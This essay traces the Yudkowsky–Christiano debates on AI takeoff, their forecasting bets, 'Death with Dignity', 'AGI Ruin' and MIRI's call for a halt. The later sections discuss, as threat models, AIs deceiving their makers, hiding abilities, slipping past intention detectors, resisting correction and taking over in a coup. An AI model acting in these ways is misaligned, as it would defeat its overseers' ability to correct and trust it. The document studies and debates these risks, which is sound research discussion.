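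They had some numbers for Go. Before DeepMind took up the game, the best programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength. DeepMind's strongest program was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012, which amounted to sixteen years of progress at the earlier rate in five years. Christiano first estimated that it was about five years ahead of the trend, then revised that to about ten. He did not think this weakened his case, because few people had spent money on Go before DeepMind did, whereas he expected huge sums to go into AI long before it became dangerous, and a crowded field leaves fewer big gains for a newcomer to find.

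Christiano had imagined trillions of dollars going into AI and hardware, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Later that month, in another exchange with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said that investing more than $50 billion in a single model would make the world feel at least a little more like Christiano's. AI did go on to attract investment on a very large scale. By November 2026 Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Those commitments cover much more than one model, but they are good evidence for Christiano's account of the years before AGI. They are weaker evidence against a sudden jump, because Yudkowsky had allowed that a trillion dollars might go into AI research and that the fatal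 system might still be a "weird prototype off to one side".

In her 2020 draft report, Cotra tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She used "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, or the total that nervous systems performed over evolution, to estimate how much computation training such an AI would take. She then projected when falling prices and rising budgets would make that affordable. Her median was about 2050. Yudkowsky attacked the method in his long essay on forecasting, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He also pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and got a date of 2010.

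Holden Karnofsky replied that he used Cotra's framework to set rough bounds on the date, not to pick a year. He argued that if an expensive method would probably work by 2050, a cleverer one could only bring the date forward. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up much of what people wanted from the report. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040.

### The forecasts and their results

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying events would surprise people like Christiano without naming any in advance, and he offered to bet on almost anything. They had trouble finding a subject because each thought his own view fitted the everyday world, and both would have forecast the next few years by extending the same trends. In November they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems.

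Yudkowsky suspected that AI could get much better at proving theorems with more effort, and said he would not be surprised if an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. Christiano at first put the chance of that at about 1%. His median guess was that in five years AI would solve a tenth of the harder-to-automate problems on the IMO shortlist. He became less confident after looking up past contests, where four correct answers had sometimes been enough for gold. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives their final probabilities that an AI would win gold in any contest from 2022 to 2025 as 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was also about 8% at the time.

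They scored the bet in bits, using the ratio of the probabilities that each man gave to what actually happened:

- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If no AI does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13, or about 1/8 of a bit.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. Christiano confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won the bit. One bit means an observer who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano originally wrote this interpretation into the terms, but moved it to a footnote and toned it down after a reader objected that neither man had thought about the question for long.

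Christiano did better with a separate forecast. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases he counted problem 3. The 2025 models failed on problem 6. DeepMind's system had solved problem 6 in 2024, after more time than the contest allows, but that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the system could not solve it. Christiano's forecast therefore held under his rule, but only narrowly. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this outcome.

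It is less clear how much the bet shows about takeoff. Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends on how much effort people put in rather than on gradual scaling. But he thought the bet had little to do with his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky, because both were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in the field. One reader guessed that most deep-learning researchers would have given a probability above 16%. If so, Yudkowsky won because his forecast was closer to ordinary opinion in the field, and his theory of intelligence contributed little.

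The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, provides a second comparison. Christiano and colleagues discussed it in September 2021. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before the world economy sustained growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky leaned towards the proof coming first, but was not ready to bet on it at 80%. The hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026, when world growth was still far below 7%. Even the American economy was growing at only 4.3% a year, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Yudkowsky had suggested that this order of events would fit his view of the future better than Christiano's. But Christiano had said the next day that such a proof would not surprise him much, so it is only mild evidence for Yudkowsky's view over his.

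The proofs of 2026 do not settle Yudkowsky's argument with Ngo either. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Yudkowsky had told Ngo that a "shallow" mind might manage something like this by memorising a vast number of patterns from practice and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. Ngo had imagined an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than people do. Either kind of system could have produced the proof without goals in the outside world.

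Yudkowsky's doubts about GPT-style models have held up fairly well. He suspected that "Stack More Layers alone", meaning ever larger versions of GPT-3, would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. He expected the dangerous system to have a dial that let its owner make it more capable by having it search for longer. OpenAI has since released models called GPT-6, but the labs did not rely on scaling alone. They added reinforcement learning and taught models to reason at length before answering, so users can now get better answers by using more computing time, which is close to the dial he described. But the systems are still large neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and they have gone further than he or Soares expected. Soares had already admitted in 2021 that GPT-3 surprised him.

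Yudkowsky did less well on self-driving cars. He thought it more likely than not that AI companies would be able to build one only when their technology was close to ending the world. Waymo's driverless taxis now give more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Their technology is nowhere near that dangerous. He had mentioned this outcome as a possibility, but a less likely one.

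Yudkowsky's forecast of the final stage is still unresolved. He expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AI that would destroy the world if its owner turned it up, but warned that he was less sure of this than of some other things. People disagree on whether that first level has been reached. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). If it arrives at the end of 2027, Yudkowsky's five-year limit would end at the end of 2032.

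## From "Death with Dignity" to the call for a halt, 2022 to 2026

On 1 April 2022, a month after MIRI released the last of the logs, Yudkowsky posted an essay titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He had used the phrase about dignity several times in the 2021 conversations, where few people would have seen it. The essay drew more than five hundred comments.

### Dignity, measured in bits

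Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and put its chance of survival at "0%", a rounded figure. Elsewhere in the essay, he imagined a lab trying a scheme whose chance of success looked more like 0.1%, and recalled fighting hardest when the odds of survival seemed to be around 50%.

When the odds are this low, even doubling them makes no visible difference, and people lose heart. Yudkowsky suggested that they aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity", and he defined dignity as humanity's log-odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the log-odds in bits are

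log₂(p / (1 − p)).

A project that raises p from 1% to 2% adds about one bit of dignity, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% adds about 0.06 bits. Both add one percentage point, so dignity would be a strange way to compare worlds that start from different odds. The measure does no harm among people in the same world, since whatever raises the log-odds most also raises the probability most. It only changes how the work feels, because somebody who cannot expect to save the world can still expect to add a fraction of a bit.

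Yudkowsky also hoped that a more dignified world would be better able to use a "miracle", or favourable surprise. He warned readers not to count on one, using the analogy that when engineers misunderstand rocketry, their rocket usually explodes sooner than they expected.

Yudkowsky spends much of the essay warning against desperate schemes. A person might reason that everyone will die if their plan fails, so they may as well assume that it will work. He replied that people who think like this do it again at the next piece of bad news. After three such assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. He added that plans in this field do much worse than they look. If one seems at first to have a 40% chance of working, he would put its real chance at zero.

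He rejected lying and crime for similar reasons. If honest people start to deceive others for a good cause, nobody will have reason to believe them when they need to cooperate. He also thought that no extreme and unethical act would save the world, so people would be giving up their ethics for nothing. One reader objected that breaking a moral rule is worth it for even a tiny improvement in the odds. Another answered that people judge such tiny improvements badly and often mistake a harmful act for a helpful one. That answer is safer to rely on than Yudkowsky's argument about extreme acts, which won't deter anyone who thinks they might work.

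Readers were unsure how much of this he meant because of the date. When an imaginary questioner asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" before hinting at the opposite. A MIRI colleague later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, that the jokes were the title and that answer. MIRI had not adopted hopelessness as a policy, and its researchers did not all share Yudkowsky's view. In a survey the colleague had run a year earlier, the five who replied put the chance of catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

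In the same comment, the colleague guessed that both men had gone from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier", and had also come to think that frank discussion would improve the odds. Yudkowsky's own explanation in the essay was that he had tried for some time to avoid panicking people, and it hadn't worked. Soares's gloom in 2021 was partly a return to an old opinion. In 2014 the Financial Times had reported that he saw only a 5% chance that people would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where some key people impressed him, but lost that hope when they turned out to understand less than he had thought.

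### The list of lethalities

Two months later Yudkowsky set out the technical case in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which MIRI has since reissued in an edited version. He called it a poorly organised list of rants. Many of its 43 numbered points repeat the 2021 logs, but he was much clearer about what he was asking for.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment." Critics often assumed that he wanted more than this, such as a mathematical guarantee or an AI with perfect human values. He also thought the problem was solvable, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But scientists normally discover what such a textbook would contain by failing many times, and he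 expected the first serious failure with a dangerous AGI to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky argued that training makes this worse. Developers correct an AI by letting it act, judging the result and adjusting the system. They can only do this safely while the AI is too weak to kill them, so its good behaviour has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones. He had already told Shah that he expected abilities to carry over much better than goals, and in the list he explained why. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but a wrong goal that happens to produce good behaviour in training causes no failure that would lead to its correction.

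He also doubted that developers could rely on their own judgements as the standard. Human raters make systematic mistakes, and an AI that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will learn those mistakes too. A tool that detects bad intentions has a similar weakness. If developers train an AI until the tool stops flagging it, the AI may end up with better intentions, or with bad ones that the tool misses.

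This last argument is a good reason not to train against a detector carelessly, but it does not establish which of the two results to expect. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of that team commented anonymously on the list. One of them made this same complaint and thought Yudkowsky had worded the point as if developers would definitely get the deceptive model.

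### What his critics accepted

Christiano answered with a list of his own, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He agreed with Yudkowsky on a great deal. He thought there was a good chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He expected AI to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable within years, or possibly months. He also agreed that many alignment projects did not address the key difficulties.

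Christiano's best objection was that although people have to get alignment right the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone, they can learn from plenty of failures before then. Yudkowsky had argued that if deception emerges at a typical point among the problems of superintelligence, about half of those problems will first appear after AIs have begun to deceive their makers. Christiano replied that researchers can deliberately study deception in weaker systems. He argued that they will die anyway if they fail to solve it, and that solving it would let them go on to study the other half.

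He made a related argument that training selects against AIs that lie in wait and hide their abilities, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things. Before anyone has an AI that can design nanomachines, he argued, people will have seen one do something slightly less impressive and will have used it for research, including alignment research. He also thought animal breeding was a better comparison for AI training than evolution, because breeders choose the traits they want. If the friendliest people alive had been carefully breeding humans for friendliness, he would expect the breeding to work up to roughly the present range of human behaviour, and to break down only far beyond it.

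Christiano considered MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility weak evidence that nobody could find one. He thought MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields solve routinely. This judgment is harsh, but it follows from how little work anyone had done on alignment by then.

Christiano warned that he had stated most of his disagreements without argument, so his list is more useful for locating the dispute than for settling it. He was surely right that people can experiment before the critical try, but the lessons may not hold for a much more capable system, and Yudkowsky had rested his case on that point. Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky rarely made forecasts by which others could judge his intuitions. Their Olympiad bet, which Yudkowsky later won, was an exception.

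The DeepMind team agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger more than about what would be needed to survive it:

| Reaction of the eight | Some of the claims |
|---|---|
| Most agreement | An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. Training an AI on a goal does not give it that goal. Accepting correction goes against the grain of planning for outcomes. |
| Most disagreement | Survival requires a pivotal act. A surviving world would already have a plan. Nobody can train people to spot these dangers for themselves. |
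| Most divided | The world cannot cooperate to avoid AGI. Narrow AI is not enough. Abilities carry over further than alignment does. |

The eight often agreed with a claim as stated but thought it less important than Yudkowsky did, and a single score could not record both opinions. They also worked for the company he expected to destroy the world, which might have inclined them to think the problem manageable, though they still agreed that a superintelligence could take over.

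They were divided over cooperation. One member thought that Western labs could feasibly cooperate, and that this might buy time or even be enough. Another pointed out that extreme things happen in politics when circumstances are extreme. Christiano also thought that it would be unusual for governments to succeed in restricting AI by ordinary political means, but much more likely than Yudkowsky's odds of survival implied. So in the summer of 2022, some of Yudkowsky's critics had more faith in political restraint than he did.

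### Soares on other people's plans

In July 2022 Soares went through more than a dozen research proposals and asked whether each would survive what he called the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly begin to work in many new areas but its alignment does not. He judged that at least nine of the proposals assumed the problem away or tried to get around it. He thought the problem was "normally hard", and that humanity was on course to die because almost nobody was working on it.

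One of the nine was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knew how to make a highly capable AI keep pursuing any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamond, which is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Truth is a much harder target because it depends on what the listener understands and on what counts as misleading them. The Truthful AI paper has an appendix on alignment, whose main author answered that the paper had never offered truthfulness as a way around the central problems. The appendix had predicted that work on truthfulness would run into many of the same difficulties, so the two agreed on the technical point.

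Christiano's Alignment Research Center was working on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means training one system to report what another knows, including any plans to deceive. In the exchange with Christiano, Soares foresaw two ways this could fail. First, an AI might gain new abilities by some route other than gradient descent, as humans gained most of theirs through culture rather than genes, and the training process could not easily correct it. Second, the AI might invent concepts that the reporting system could not interpret.

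Christiano replied that he had considered such routes, including an AI searching internally for good policies or working out better ways to think. He found real problems but no dealbreakers, and he asked Soares to describe a particular computation on which the method would fail. A reader objected that describing the problem concretely might be the hard part. Christiano answered that he was asking for examples rather than a formal theory, and that cryptographers also make progress by fixing one specific attack at a time. The reader accepted this.

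Christiano's request was fair, because a general warning about unknown failures applies equally to every plan and so can't help anyone choose between plans. But Soares could be right about the danger and still be unable to meet the request, if the first clear example is an AI that nobody can correct.

Ngo replied that he gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Shah said that his work did not address the sharp left turn because he thought it unlikely. Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and has since told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AIs will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He still finds the arguments suggestive enough to justify a large effort to prevent this.

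### Whether hopelessness defeats itself

Other readers criticised the attitude rather than the estimate. Jeffrey Ladish wrote *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) within days of the April essay. An "out" in card games is a card that could still win a losing game. Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was losing badly and that people should maximise its log-odds, but he found Yudkowsky's slogan depressing. "Dying with dignity" normally describes terminally ill patients who stop fighting. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that constantly hearing how every plan would fail had hurt their motivation.

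Andrew Critch had raised a similar worry about the 2021 chat, and Yudkowsky had partly conceded it in his preface. Critch worried that lab leaders who heard that their rivals would never cooperate would have less reason to cooperate themselves. Ladish's simpler concern was that if good researchers gave up, nobody would find the plan that might have worked.

The evidence is all anecdotal, and it is mixed. One reader wrote that the essay had brought them to tears, and another that it had helped finally convince them to try to solve alignment. Ladish did not know how large the effect was. Several commenters pointed out that his alternative had a drawback too. A card player knows which cards are left in the deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs, and people who believe they have found the only one may do something reckless to reach it.

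This counts against the slogan by Yudkowsky's own standard, because a phrase that drives away useful researchers lowers humanity's log-odds of survival. It doesn't show that his estimate was wrong, and he would not have hidden the estimate to keep people cheerful. Holden Karnofsky also rejected the estimate. In *Success without dignity* (Karnofsky, 2023), he argued that things could go many different ways and that humanity might survive through luck, and that this made extra effort more valuable.

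### The call for a halt

In September 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that public alarm would bring more than a short delay. He still thought so in April 2022, when he wrote that people do not suddenly become more reasonable because they are scared. Soares was no more hopeful that July. He thought the chance of an agreement between the labs had disappeared in late 2015, and that officials would not be able to tell a real solution from a bad one.

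In March 2023, Yudkowsky published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* in TIME. Thousands of people had just signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, which he thought was too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and he wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. Some readers took this as a call for violence. Others pointed out that he was asking governments to adopt and enforce a policy, as they do with other treaties, not proposing that anyone attack a data centre now.

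He still held his earlier analysis. In 2021 he had said that governments could not stop the spread of AGI unless they were willing to risk nuclear war over it, and in TIME he asked them to accept that risk. He had made the same exception in the 2022 list of lethalities, where he wrote that restraint by the leading labs would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. In TIME, nine months later, he demanded the worldwide stop that he had mentioned in the list as a condition nobody would meet.

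He explained in the article that, according to friends, when people outside the industry first heard that AGI might kill everyone, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it. This reaction gave him a "tiny flash of hope" because it was saner than what he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

MIRI changed course with him. In its January 2024 strategy update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, ranked policy and communications above research, and credited the release of ChatGPT with making extinction a respectable subject for policymakers. MIRI (2024) explained in its April newsletter that it had changed its strategy because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. It also hoped that speaking candidly would bring its main concerns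 into the range of opinions that people can voice in politics.

Taking up lobbying was consistent with thinking survival almost impossible. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving with a halt and none without one, raising the chance of a halt from 2% to 10% raises the chance of survival from 1% to 5%, a gain of about 2.4 bits of dignity. If alignment research has almost no chance of finishing in time, pursuing a treaty is a better use of effort, even if the treaty is unlikely. The weak point in this argument is the estimate of what lobbying can achieve, because MIRI had much less experience in lobbying than in mathematics.

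In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI (2025) told prospective donors that it had never tried anything like the book and its publicity before. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title literally, but their claim is conditional: everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding. A reader can accept that and still expect humanity to survive by not building one, whereas in the April 2022 essay Yudkowsky had told readers not to get their hopes up about surviving.

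The book also addresses Soares's old objection that an unaligned AGI gets cheaper to build each year. A ban on large training runs would gradually fail if better chips and algorithms let people do the same work with less computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international authority to monitor any collection of more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and governments to prohibit research that makes AI training more efficient. OpenAI's brief pauses in 2026 did not restrict chips or research at any other company.
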